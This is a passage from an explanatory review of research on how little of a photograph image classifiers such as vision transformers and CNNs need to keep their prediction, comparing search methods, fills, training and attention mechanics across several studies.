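For every model, results from the two image samples differ by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the ranking does not come from the choice of photographs. But the ranking does not separate transformers from CNNs. A ConvNeXt, which is a CNN with no attention, has the smallest sets, and ViT-Huge V1, a transformer, needs more of the image than any of the ResNets.

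Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to have smaller sets. This holds within the ConvNeXt and EVA families but not within the standard ViTs, where both Huge models need more of the image than the Large one. The fifteen models also differ in pretraining data and input size, and developers usually give their largest models the most data and often the highest-resolution images. Input size matters even when researchers report percentages, because 5% of an image 448 pixels wide contains four times as many pixels as 5% of the same image at 224 pixels wide.

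The study's statistical tests cannot separate these causes. The five families differ significantly (p < 0.001), and so do the models within each family, except for the Inceptions. But the tests treat images as the sample, and each family has only three models, so they show that these fifteen models differ without establishing that architecture is the reason. A check on 50 images from another collection, Caltech-256, also found differences between the families and has the same limitation.

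### The search can matter more than the model

Inception v3 appears in both studies, which allows a rough check on the method. Carter and colleagues found that 9.1% of the image was enough for a confidence of 0.9, while Kelly and colleagues needed 23.9% just to recover the label, which is usually much easier. The baselines were nearly the same, but the weights came from different software libraries, and Carter and colleagues searched only images that the model already classified with high confidence. These differences may explain some of the gap. Much of it probably comes from the search method, since Carter and colleagues' gradient-based search can select scattered pixels from anywhere in the image, while ReX, which Kelly and colleagues used, favours compact regions.

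Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other. But if ReX overestimates how much of an image Inception needs by a factor of two or more, it may overestimate by different factors for the other models. ReX would give a small figure for a model that classifies well from a few intact regions on a blank background, and a large one for a model that does this badly, even if both could predict the label from the same amount of information.

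Kelly and colleagues similarly suggest that the size of a set indicates how well a model handles the unnatural images that ReX produces, and that the Inception models handle them worst. The two families with the smallest sets, ConvNeXt-V2 and EVA, both used masked-image pretraining, so these networks had already been trained on images that were mostly missing.

The figures are also weak evidence about confidence. Kelly and colleagues describe the large models as "highly confident in their predictions", yet they acknowledge that a model's confidence on its sufficient set is sometimes very low. These statements can both be true, for instance if the first refers to full images or to only some of the sets. Their tables don't give the confidence on the sets, and they leave the relation between confidence and size to later work. For EVA-Giant, 5.4% of an image is therefore enough, on average, to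 put the original label first, but the percentage needed for a confidence of 0.9 is unknown and could be considerably higher.

### Small transformers can need more than small CNNs

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite of what the EVA figures suggest. They compared thirteen models that were mostly similar in accuracy and size (19 to 28 million parameters, apart from the much larger VGG19). They used the beam search described earlier (7 × 7 grid, 90% of the full confidence, blurred fill) and repeated it for four of the models with zeros instead of the blurred fill.

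| Model | Type | Patches out of 49, blurred fill | Share of image | Patches out of 49, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 5.50 | 11.2% | 6.33 |
| DeiT-S distilled | Distilled transformer | 5.77 | 11.8% | – |
| PiT-S distilled | Distilled transformer | 5.86 | 12.0% | – |
| ResNet50-C2 | Newer CNN | 5.94 | 12.1% | – |
| ResNet50-D | Newer CNN | 6.02 | 12.3% | – |
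| ConvNeXt-T | Newer CNN | 6.14 | 12.5% | 6.98 |
| ResNet50-C1 | Newer CNN | 6.37 | 13.0% | – |
| VGG19 | Older CNN | 7.17 | 14.6% | – |
| ResNet50 | Older CNN | 7.28 | 14.9% | 7.65 |
| PiT-S | Transformer | 7.49 | 15.3% | – |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 7.72 | 15.8% | – |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.01 | 16.3% | 6.99 |
| Nest-T | Transformer | 8.77 | 17.9% | – |

With the blurred fill, ordinary transformers need the most patches. DeiT-S, a small ViT, needs 7.72, compared with about 6 for the newer CNNs. Jiang and colleagues also found that two patches, or 4% of the image, were enough for up to 20% of the images with newer CNNs and distilled transformers, but for only about 10% with ordinary transformers.

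A *distilled* transformer is trained to predict the correct labels and also to reproduce the answers of a teacher network, which was a CNN for the models in this study. Distillation reduces the number of patches needed from 7.72 to 5.77 for DeiT-S and from 7.49 to 5.86 for PiT-S, without changing their basic design. Similarly, newer versions of ResNet50, which were trained on more heavily altered images, need about one patch fewer than the original. Training therefore changes the size of a sufficient set about as much as replacing convolution with attention does.

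Smaller design choices also matter, such as how a network rescales its internal values. Switching from layer normalisation to group normalisation, two common ways of doing this, raised the average from 6.56 patches to 7.96 in a ConvNeXt with smaller filters, and from 7.46 to 9.42 in a Swin transformer with smaller attention windows. These changes are as large as the gaps between the families in the table.

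Retraining the same model also changes the result slightly. Over three training runs, DeiT-S averaged 8.01 patches with a standard deviation of 0.74. The original ResNet50, at 7.28, is within one standard deviation of that average, so the data do not clearly separate DeiT-S from the older CNNs. The gap between DeiT-S and its distilled version is more reliable, since the distilled version averaged 5.72 patches with a standard deviation of 0.21.

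The choice of baseline is the biggest problem for a general claim about transformers. When zeros replace the blur, the ResNet50, ConvNeXt and LeViT sets grow, but Swin-T's sets shrink from 8.01 patches to 6.99. Swin-T then needs no more patches than ConvNeXt-T and fewer than ResNet50. Jiang and colleagues suggest that zeros suppress the evidence for every class, including the correct one's competitors, so fewer patches are enough to make the model confident. This would explain the result for Swin-T, but not why the other three models' sets grew. They tested no other undistilled transformer with zeros, so the study doesn't show whether Swin-T is typical.

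### Why the studies disagree

The ReX study and the beam search study have no model in common, so they cannot contradict each other about any particular network. Their criteria also differ, which can change the result. In the four-patch picture from the previous section, the smallest set was twice as large when it had to keep 90% of the confidence as when it only had to keep the same label.

The size of the unit also matters, because ReX can stop after any pixel while the beam search adds 2% of the image at a time. EVA-Giant's ReX average of 5.4% would be fewer than three patches. If a model needs only part of a patch, the beam search still counts the whole patch. This probably narrows the differences between models, and the beam search averages do span a smaller range (11% to 18%) than those in the ReX study (5% to 25%).

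The studies also filled the hidden areas differently. The Swin-T result shows that changing the fill can change the models' ranking even when the search, criterion and images stay the same.

The choice of models is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ. Jiang and colleagues compared small networks of roughly equal size and accuracy, which makes theirs the better test of architecture. They found a modest difference, and which architecture needed less of the image depended on the fill. Kelly and colleagues included networks many times larger, with far more pretraining, and found the smallest sets in both transformers and CNNs. Neither study supports the claim that attention itself lets a model make a prediction from less of the image.

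### Fixing the size and measuring the confidence

Trędowicz and colleagues tested their SEAMS masks in reverse, fixing the share of visible pixels at 10% and measuring the remaining confidence in the class. On correctly classified ImageNet images, confidence averaged 74.2% for ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT, and 76.3% for DeiT-III-B/16, a later version of DeiT. With 20% of the pixels visible, the averages were 80.2% and 83.2%, about the same as for the full images. A tenth of the pixels therefore preserved roughly nine-tenths of the average confidence. Confidence varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 25 percentage points at the 10% level.

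These results come from the best of ten methods for ranking pixels. With the same ViT and the same 10% budget, the next-best method kept a confidence of 56.4%, and SmoothGrad, a widely used gradient method, kept 14.3%. Confidence can also exceed 74.2%. On a sample of 100 images, stopping the SEAMS search after 50 steps gave 79.6%, while the usual 500 steps gave 73.1%. A longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels and fills a fixed 10% budget less well.

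The hidden pixels were not blank in this test. The researchers estimated each one from its neighbours and added a little noise, a method called noisy linear imputation. It avoids large flat areas, but it can also rebuild part of the picture. How much it rebuilds is clear from a separate experiment on 100 images with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, and the CNN ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Visible pixels | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
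|---|---|---|
| 10%, from the model's own SEAMS mask | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| 10%, scattered at random | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| 10%, one block in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| 20%, from the model's own SEAMS mask | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| 20%, scattered at random | 66.1% | 61.7% |

The transformer did almost as well with a random 10% of the pixels as with 10% chosen by a long search. Randomly scattered pixels sample every part of the scene, so interpolation turns them into a coarse version of the whole photograph. When Carter and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros instead, Inception v3 labelled fewer than 1% of images correctly from a random 10% of their pixels.

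Random selection is a hard baseline to beat because, as Trędowicz and colleagues point out, evenly scattered pixels suit interpolation better than any compact mask does. They treat the central block as the minimum baseline. Still, the random result changes what the 74.2% for ViT-B/16 means. It is the confidence that remains when a tenth of the pixels are exact and the rest are estimated, and the estimate may resemble the original quite closely.

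The same experiment gives no consistent winner between transformer and CNN. ConvNeXt-Tiny keeps more confidence at 10%, and ViT-S/16 keeps slightly more at 20%. When SEAMS chose its own budget on ten images, with a blurred fill, ConvNeXt needed less of the image but also kept less confidence:

| Model | Visible share | Confidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1.0% | 0.898 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.2% | 0.846 |
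| ViT-B/16 | 1.5% | 0.960 |
| ViT-S/16 | 1.7% | 0.934 |

Transformers and convolutional networks differ more when SEAMS preserves the vector that summarises the whole image instead of the confidence in one class. Preserving the vector took 8.6% of the image for ViT-S/16 and 11.3% for ViT-B/16, but 2.8% and 2.0% for the two ConvNeXts, with similar fidelity. Ten images are too few to establish a general result, but this suggests that a ViT's summary vector contains much information that isn't needed to predict a single class.

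The models in all these studies date from 2023 or earlier. The newest encoder Trędowicz and colleagues used is DINOv2, and they leave multimodal models, which combine images with language, to future work. Their figures therefore do not cover later image encoders such as Meta's DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2.

### Do different models need the same pixels?

Two models could each need 5% of an image and need entirely different parts of it. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between sets with the Dice coefficient:

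$$D(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The overlap measure is 1 if two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they share none. The researchers used the best model from each of five families and the validation images that all five models labelled correctly.

| | ConvNeXt | ViT-Large | ResNet-152 | Inception V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EVA-Giant** | 0.287 | 0.253 | 0.165 | 0.141 |
| **ConvNeXt** | | 0.304 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
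| **ViT-Large** | | | 0.232 | 0.225 |
| **ResNet-152** | | | | 0.282 |

The overlaps are low, and they are not consistently higher between models of the same type. The highest is between ViT-Large, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. EVA-Giant, also a transformer, overlaps more with ConvNeXt than with ViT-Large.

Some of these values are low partly because the sets differ in size. On correctly labelled images, EVA-Giant's sets average 5.2% of the image and Inception V4's average 22.4%. Even if every EVA pixel were inside the Inception set, the coefficient would be only 0.38. Based on the average sizes, the measured 0.141 implies that roughly 37% of EVA's pixels are inside Inception's set, compared with 22% under random placement. EVA and ConvNeXt share about a third of EVA's pixels, compared with 5% to 8% by chance. The large modern models' sets therefore overlap far more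 than chance predicts, while EVA's and Inception's overlap only a little more.

Different models can need very different sets of pixels from the same photograph. For a picture of a seashell, most of the models needed a piece of the upper shell, but ResNet-152 needed a few pixels in a different region. For a pinwheel, only two of the best models had any pixels in common. Models with similar sets can also give different labels. For a photograph that ImageNet labels "home theater", EVA and a ConvNeXt had very similar sets, but EVA labeled it "home theater" and the ConvNeXt labeled it "television".

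A low overlap could mean that the search is unstable, and Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with only one seed. Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the SEAMS search on ConvNeXt-Tiny and found that two masks shared about 60% of the area they covered together, close to the 62% for ViT-S/16. Masks from the two different models shared 13%, which corresponds to a Dice coefficient of about 0.22, in the same range as the values from ReX. Random variation in the search therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between the models.

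Architecture may not explain the rest, because the repeated SEAMS searches used one trained network, and a second network of the same design might also give different results. Carter and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the 5% of pixels most useful to one ResNet18, which labelled 94.8% of the reduced images correctly. Another ResNet18, with the same training data but a different random start, labelled 25.8% correctly, compared with 29.2% for ResNet20, 27.5% for VGG16 and 10% for guessing. The second ResNet18 did no better than the other designs, so a different random start was enough to make most of the pixel sets useless. The team also found that averaging the scores of five networks produced a group that needs larger sets than any single member, as one would expect if each member responds to different pixels.

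### Showing one model another model's pixels

An image can contain several sufficient sets, so each model may still succeed on the other's pixels even when the overlap is low. Researchers check this by *cross-testing*, in which they choose pixels with one model and show them to another.

Jiang and colleagues did this with heat maps. A method called iGOS++ ranks the parts of an image by their importance to the first model, on a grid of 28 × 28. Starting from a heavily blurred copy, the researchers restore the original pixels in that order and average the second model's confidence over all the steps. They then adjust for how confident that model usually is:

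$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $s$ is the model's average confidence over the steps, $t$ is its average confidence on full images, and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. A score of 0 means that $s$ is no higher than $b$, so restoring pixels didn't raise average confidence, and a score of 1 means that $s$ equals $t$. Scores can exceed 1 because some models are more confident on part of an image than on all of it.

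Most models score between 0.9 and 1 on their own heat maps and around 0.8 on other models' maps. Models of the same type usually score higher on each other's maps. DeiT-S, for example, scores 0.95 on the maps of its distilled version and 0.79 on ConvNeXt-T's. Distillation makes transformers more similar to CNNs.

ConvNeXt-T scores 0.82 on the maps of VGG19, the oldest design in the study, but VGG19 scores only 0.65 on ConvNeXt-T's maps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely on a small range of features, and that newer networks use these features along with others. Flaws in the heat maps could also explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the blur with zeros, ConvNeXt-T had an unadjusted score of 0.71 on VGG19's maps and 0.68 on its own. A perfect ranking for ConvNeXt-T would score at least as high as one made for another network, so iGOS++ must be missing some of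 what ConvNeXt-T relies on. The flaws in ConvNeXt-T's maps may therefore lower VGG19's score too, regardless of which features the two networks share.

These scores are much higher than the 25.8% from Carter and colleagues' twin networks, but the tests differ in difficulty. The heat maps are coarse, so they select whole areas of an object, and the score averages over many steps at which much of the image is already visible. The CIFAR-10 test used 51 separate pixels on a uniform background. Its results suggest that fine patterns are specific to one network, while larger areas carry information many networks can use.

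The SEAMS masks fall between these extremes, keeping 10% of the image and filling the gaps by interpolation. When Trędowicz and colleagues gave ViT-S/16 the pixels from ConvNeXt-Tiny's mask, its confidence in the class averaged 60.3%. That is slightly more than the 58.8% it had with its own mask, although the two models' masks barely overlap. ConvNeXt-Tiny averaged 53.6% with ViT-S/16's pixels and 67.7% with its own. With random pixels, ViT-S/16 averaged 51.6% and ConvNeXt-Tiny 43.9%, so using the other model's mask instead added 8 to 10 percentage points in each case.

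## Why can a transformer classify an image that is mostly hidden?

A transformer can correctly classify a mostly hidden image only if the visible part contains evidence for its label, and most photographs repeat such evidence in many places. Nearly every patch of a zebra's flank has stripes, for example, and stripes rule out most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But this redundancy is a property of the image, so it cannot explain why one network classifies such an image correctly and another does not. That difference depends on what each network computes and how it learned to compute it.

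### Removing patches at random

In the best-known test, from 2021, Naseer and colleagues divided each image into the usual 14 × 14 grid and set some of the 196 patches to zero, a procedure they call PatchDrop. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged five runs. With half the patches hidden at random, DeiT-S, a small ViT, still classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, which has about as many parameters, classified 0.1% correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches hidden, leaving about 20 visible.

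These patches were random, so the result is good evidence that photographs are redundant, and that a random half is usually enough for a network that can use it. The result is weaker evidence about how transformers and CNNs differ. Carter and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues found that ResNet50, a CNN, can often classify an image from far less than half of it when a search chooses the visible parts.

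ResNet50 probably fails on PatchDrop because of the black squares themselves, a case of missingness bias. Hiding a random half of the patches scatters 98 hard-edged black squares over the image. These squares line up exactly with the transformer's patches, so each token starts out either intact or blank, whereas a CNN's filters slide across the borders and mix black pixels with visible ones. ViTs also usually train on heavily altered images, while the original ResNet50 trained on less altered ones.

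Two other versions of PatchDrop choose which patches to hide by ranking them with DINO, a ViT trained without labels whose CLS token mostly attends to the main object. One version hides the highest-ranked patches and the other the lowest-ranked, and the transformers were more robust than CNNs in both. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that hiding up to half of the least-attended patches left accuracy almost unchanged. The percentages for the highest-ranked patches measure attention, not area. Half of an image's "foreground information" can lie in 10% of its pixels, so hiding it may leave 90% of the image visible.

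### A classifier trained on partial images

In *Collapse of Patches*, Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how much training matters. They trained a base-sized ViT for three more epochs (passes through the training images) while hiding between 0% and 99% of the patches. They dropped the hidden patches' tokens rather than blacking the patches out, so the network received shorter sequences.

The researchers also ranked the patches in advance. A separate network learned to rebuild each patch from the others, selecting which ones to use while noise covered the rest. Its selections concentrated on a subset of the patches, which is direct evidence that much of an image is predictable from a few of its parts. The researchers then applied PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, so that a patch ranks high if many others depend on it. The ranking uses no class labels.

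The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each version labelled correctly:

| Training images | Patches kept in the test | All visible | 70% visible | 50% visible | 22% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Random | 82.9% | 80.0% | 74.4% | 22.4% |
| Complete | Highest-ranked | 82.8% | 78.1% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
| Partial, random patches | Random | 83.1% | 81.3% | 78.9% | 67.3% |
| Partial, highest-ranked patches | Highest-ranked | 83.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 70.6% |

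Training on random partial images raised accuracy by 45 percentage points when 22% of the patches (56 of 256) were visible. Using ranked patches added only another 3 points. For the ViT trained on complete images, ranking helped when very little was visible, but did slightly worse than random selection when 50% or 70% of the patches were visible.

The hidden patches may also contribute to the 70.6%. The ranking network receives the whole image, and its top patches tend to outline the main shapes, so their positions alone reveal something about the object. The positions of random patches don't, and those patches still gave 67.3%, so this effect cannot be large.

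The first row shows that attention does not guarantee robustness. This ordinary ViT's accuracy fell to 22.4% with 78% of its patches gone, while Naseer and colleagues report about 60% for a DeiT model with 80% hidden. Training may explain much of the gap. DeiT is a ViT whose training recipe alters the images heavily, whereas Guo and colleagues varied theirs only with horizontal flips. The tests also hide patches differently, and a sequence of 56 tokens may differ more from an ordinary ViT's training inputs than a full sequence with blank patches does.

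### What attention does with missing patches

The CLS token collects information through a weighted average. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, write the last such step as

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_{j \in T} \pi_j v_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens, $s_i$ is a score for how well token $i$ matches what the CLS token is looking for, and $v_i$ is the information that token $i$ supplies. The weights $\pi_i$ add up to one, and $z$ is the result. If only the tokens in a smaller set $S$ remain, and their scores stay the same, the weights become

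$$\pi_i^S = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} = \frac{\pi_i}{\sum_{j \in S} \pi_j}$$

Each remaining weight therefore grows by the same factor. Suppose ten patches of a dog's head have a weight of 4% each, and the other 186 patches share the remaining 60%. Dropping those 186 tokens raises the weight of each head patch to 10%, and $z$ becomes an average of the head patches alone. The weights still sum to 100%, as they do with all 196 tokens, so later layers receive a vector of roughly the usual size.

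Blank patches are harder to deal with because their tokens stay in the average. If the 186 blank tokens kept their old scores, they would still make up 60% of the average while contributing nothing useful. If each of their scores fell by 2, their weights would shrink by a factor of about seven before renormalising, and the tokens showing the head would make up 83% of the average. A network has to learn to give blank patches low scores. DeiT-B has evidently learned this, since Naseer and colleagues found that its early layers attend to the whole image and its later layers mostly to the visible patches.

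This arithmetic covers one step with fixed scores and values. In a complete ViT, earlier layers mix information between patches, so removing some patches also changes the remaining tokens. Renormalisation explains why the CLS token's input doesn't fade when patches disappear, but not why ten patches contain enough information to choose among 1,000 classes.

Training can also concentrate the weights on a few patches. Dai and colleagues studied ViTs that learn without labels, by matching the output of a slowly changing copy of themselves. They calculated how the training signal for the whole image reaches each patch through the CLS token's attention:

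$$\nabla_{v_i} \mathcal{L} = \pi_i\, g, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i u_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training reduces, and $g$ is its gradient with respect to $z$. The number $u_i$ is positive if more attention to patch $i$ would lower the loss. Both signals are proportional to the attention that the patch already has. In the dog example, a patch on the dog's head gets a signal through $v_i$ about twelve times as strong as an average patch elsewhere. Useful patches that already have high attention therefore tend to gain more attention. In a trained network, the rank correlation between a patch's attention and the size of its training signal was 0.925.

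The favoured patches often show an animal's eyes or mouth. Dai and colleagues also prove that an image-level loss gives a network little reason to use the others. If some weighted average of a few patches comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, then there are attention weights that put at most a share $\eta$ on all other patches and come within

$$\varepsilon + 2LB\eta$$

of that lowest loss. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the vectors $v_i$, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with $z$. The result shows that such a solution exists, not that training finds it. And a few tokens in the last layer are not the same as a few patches of the image, because those tokens have already absorbed information from elsewhere.

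### Patches that vote alone

Attention is the only step in a ViT that passes information between patches. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, used this fact to measure how much of the task depends on combining them. Murphy trained a very small ViT on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 classes, in versions that ranged from ordinary attention to none at all. The intermediate versions pass the output of each attention head (one of 36 units that compute attention separately) through a noisy channel and add a cost for the information it carries:

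$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum (\text{information sent})$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. With a large $\beta$, a message between patches lowers the total loss only if it improves the classification considerably.

Without attention, the network scores every class separately for each patch, then averages the scores. This network labelled 69.2% of the validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary ViT. Sending about one nat of information (1.4 bits) for every ten patches added one or two percentage points, and sending about one nat per patch added roughly two more. For most images, the class probabilities were similar across the whole range of models.

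In the network without attention, the predictions from a single image's patches were often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, but their average still tended to favour the right one. With the highest penalty on attention, only one attention head remained active, and its messages seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by pasting copies of a patch into the same image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies increased from 4 to 16 to 64.

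Averaged votes would make a network robust to random hiding, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can predict an election. If the votes for a class have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the $N$ patches of an image, the average over $n$ randomly chosen patches typically differs from the full average by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For $N = 196$, this is 0.07$\sigma$ with half the patches and 0.21$\sigma$ with twenty. A search that keeps the patches with the strongest votes for the class could do better than random selection, and a few of them could give a very confident answer. This is a prediction from the design and not a measured result, because Murphy's experiments restrict what the patches exchange but do not hide any of them.

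An ordinary ViT may work differently. Murphy trained each version from scratch under its own restriction, so the 69.2% is the accuracy a network can reach when it has to rely on isolated patches. In the ordinary ViT, the patches' predictions agree much more because attention has already combined information across patches. ImageNet-100 is also easier than the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where distinguishing similar dog breeds or bird species may require more comparison between patches.

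### Partial evidence and complete combinations

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can handle missing parts of an image. In a *compositional* network, each patch adds some confidence, so losing one lowers it a little. A *disjunctive* network needs every patch in a small combination, but it has several such combinations and can use one when another is incomplete.

To tell them apart, the researchers started from each minimal sufficient set in their beam search and deleted one patch at a time, in every possible way. They stopped each path when confidence fell below half its full-image value. They call the patch combinations found along the way *sub-explanations*. A compositional network should have many of them, because its confidence falls slowly.

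| Model | Minimal sets per image | Sub-explanations with at least 80% of the confidence | With at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 54 | 297 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 58 | 468 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 222 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 980 | 5,360 |

Swin-T, a transformer, has 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 at the 50% level, but only four times as many at the 80% level. The main difference is therefore that Swin-T stays moderately confident after losing several patches.

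The large sub-explanation counts call for some caution, because larger minimal sets have more subsets. Swin-T's sets average eight patches, and a set of eight has 254 smaller subsets. Nine such sets would give about 2,300, far below the average of 7,268. That average must include images with much larger sets, or subsets that the procedure counted more than once. But set size cannot explain the whole pattern, because ConvNeXt-T has smaller sets than ResNet50 and still has 18 times as many sub-explanations.

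ConvNeXt-T is a CNN, so attention cannot be the cause either. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time. Smaller filters in ConvNeXt-T, or smaller attention windows in Swin-T, cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Changing the normalisation had a larger effect. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales all the features at one position together, while older CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature separately over many images. In the ConvNeXt with smaller filters, switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced the count from 3,090 to 673 but hardly changed the size of the minimal sets. In the modified Swin-T, the same switch reduced the count from 4,276 to 943.

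A possible reason is that batch normalisation lets a few very strong features dominate the prediction. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared feature strengths in the ConvNeXt variants. Hiding the patch that produces such a feature removes much of the model's confidence, whereas losing one feature matters less when many contribute similar amounts.

Distillation, in which a transformer learns from a CNN's answers, can have the same effect without any change in normalisation. The distilled DeiT-S had 468 sub-explanations, compared with 2,408 for the ordinary version. For PiT-S, another small transformer, the count fell from 3,862 to 334. Normalisation therefore influences which behaviour a network learns but does not determine it.

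The difference between disjunctive and compositional networks may help explain the PatchDrop results. Suppose a disjunctive network has seven minimal sets of seven patches each, on the 7 × 7 grid. If 24 of the 49 patches are removed at random, each set has about a 0.6% chance of staying complete, and the chance that at least one does is at most 4%. Having several sets helps when a pole hides a dog's head but leaves its body visible, but scattered holes damage all the sets at once. A compositional network can still add up the evidence from the remaining patches. DeiT-S and ResNet50 fit this explanation, but they are only two networks, and they differ in many other ways.

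### Masked-image pretraining

Masked-image pretraining may explain why the EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 models had the smallest sets in the ReX comparison by Kelly and colleagues. Both families were pretrained this way, according to their model records.

In *EVA*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained a one-billion-parameter ViT to reconstruct features from masked images, using 29.6 million unlabelled images. The features came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Hugging Face's *Model card for eva_giant_patch14_336.m30m_ft_in22k_in1k* lists masked pretraining for one ImageNet version of EVA-Giant. A second version started from a masked-pretrained image network and learned to match images with text before its ImageNet training. Hugging Face says its later training also dropped patches. According to MMClassification's *EVA-02*, the EVA-02 models learned to reconstruct similar features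 from masked images.

Masked pretraining also works in ConvNeXt-V2, a network without attention. Woo and colleagues (2023) designed the network together with a convolutional form of this pretraining, abbreviated FCMAE, in *ConvNeXt V2*. Hugging Face's *Model card for convnextv2_huge.fcmae* describes this pretraining for the Huge model. The two Huge models that Kelly and colleagues tested are probably its ImageNet versions for images 384 and 512 pixels wide, which are also labelled FCMAE in the results table of Hugging Face's *convnext tiny.fb in1k*.

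The six models from these families have average sets of 5.0% to 8.1% of the image, smaller than those of any of the other nine models. One explanation is that pretraining taught them to work from partial images, and that ReX measures this skill when it covers most of a photograph with zeros. Kelly and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, so this is an inference. They also compared only five families, and if the families were ranked at random, these two would take the first two places one time in ten.

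The results of Guo and colleagues make the explanation more plausible, because just three epochs of training on partial images greatly improved a ViT's accuracy on them. But their network learned to classify partial images directly, whereas EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 first learned to fill in gaps and then to classify. If that second stage used complete images, it could have weakened their ability to handle partial ones.

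Model size and the amount of training data remain competing explanations. In the ConvNeXt-V2 family, the two Huge models need less of the image than the Large one. All three share the same kind of pretraining, so something else must account for the difference.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting. Ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation, because the models with very small sets are among the most accurate in the study, and their sets are just as small on two separate samples of images from outside the training data. The networks might still rely on patterns that hold throughout ImageNet and fail elsewhere, but we can't tell whether they do from the size of a set.

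### Working from little and ignoring the rest

Under any of these explanations, a network that can classify an image from ten patches can still use all 196 when they are visible. In the softmax example, the dog's head supplied all of the CLS token's input when it was alone, but only 40% when the other patches were present.

Several measurements suggest that networks use the rest of the image even when a small part is enough to classify it. Naseer and colleagues compared the final CLS token for complete and partly hidden images. For DeiT-B, the correlation between the two was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches hidden, 0.77 with half hidden and 0.56 with three-quarters hidden. If the network had ignored those patches, hiding them would not have changed the token. The black squares that covered them may have caused part of the change, but Guo and colleagues used no black squares, and their best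 classifier still gained 12.5 percentage points in accuracy when the visible share of the image rose from 22% to 100%.

Dallain and colleagues used DINO's attention to choose small square regions of an image and revealed up to ten of them, one after another, passing only the visible tokens to the network. The network recovered most of its full accuracy with less than half of the pixels visible, but needed nearly all of them to reach full accuracy. Its certainty, measured by how strongly the class probabilities favoured a few classes, rose sharply when its prediction first became correct and kept rising as more regions appeared.

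There is also evidence that some patches matter little. In the self-supervised networks that Dai and colleagues studied, a simple classifier most often assigned the wrong object to the patches that received the least attention from the CLS token. The tokens for these patches seem to contain less information about what the patches show, as one would expect if training had little effect on them.

However, regions added late can still change the label. In the experiment by Dallain and colleagues, the network labelled some images correctly from a few regions, then incorrectly when it received more, and many of those labels later became correct again. More images were labelled correctly at least once during the ten steps than when the network received the complete picture. Some of this is luck, since ten attempts give more chances than one, but a network that ignored the added regions would have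 kept its first answer.

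## Do the sufficient pixels show what the model used in the full image?

A search for a sufficient set tests a network on an image that is mostly blank. In the full image, all the other pixels can also affect the prediction, so the network may not rely on the same set. The searches by Carter and colleagues establish only that a few pixels that mean nothing to people would have been enough for the prediction. Their claim that classifiers can base their decisions on such pixels requires a further inference about the full image.

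### A gibbon in a photograph of a butterfly

In an appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) object to this step. They ran the gradient version of SIS on a ViT with four random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. For each photograph, they searched for pixels that support the label the network had given, and then for pixels that support each of five random labels: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. The search succeeded for all twenty combinations of photograph and random label.

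| Photograph | Confidence in its own label, full image | Own label, selected pixels | Random labels, selected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel | 99.9% | 97.9% | 90.5–94.1% |
| Lycaenid (a small butterfly) | 99.6% | 93.0% | 94.3–98.3% |
| Carton | 99.6% | 90.1% | 91.8–97.9% |
| Wood rabbit | 93.4% | 96.2% | 92.1–95.4% |

The network was almost certain that the second photograph showed a butterfly, yet some of that photograph's pixels, shown alone, make it 96.3% confident of a gibbon. Pixels can therefore be sufficient for a label that the network did not give the full image. So finding a sufficient set of pixels does not prove that the network relied on them in the full image, even when the label is the one it gave.

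Such sets exist because the search has so many candidates. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways to choose ten of a ViT's 196 patches, and the number of ways to keep 5% of the image's pixels has more than 4,000 digits.

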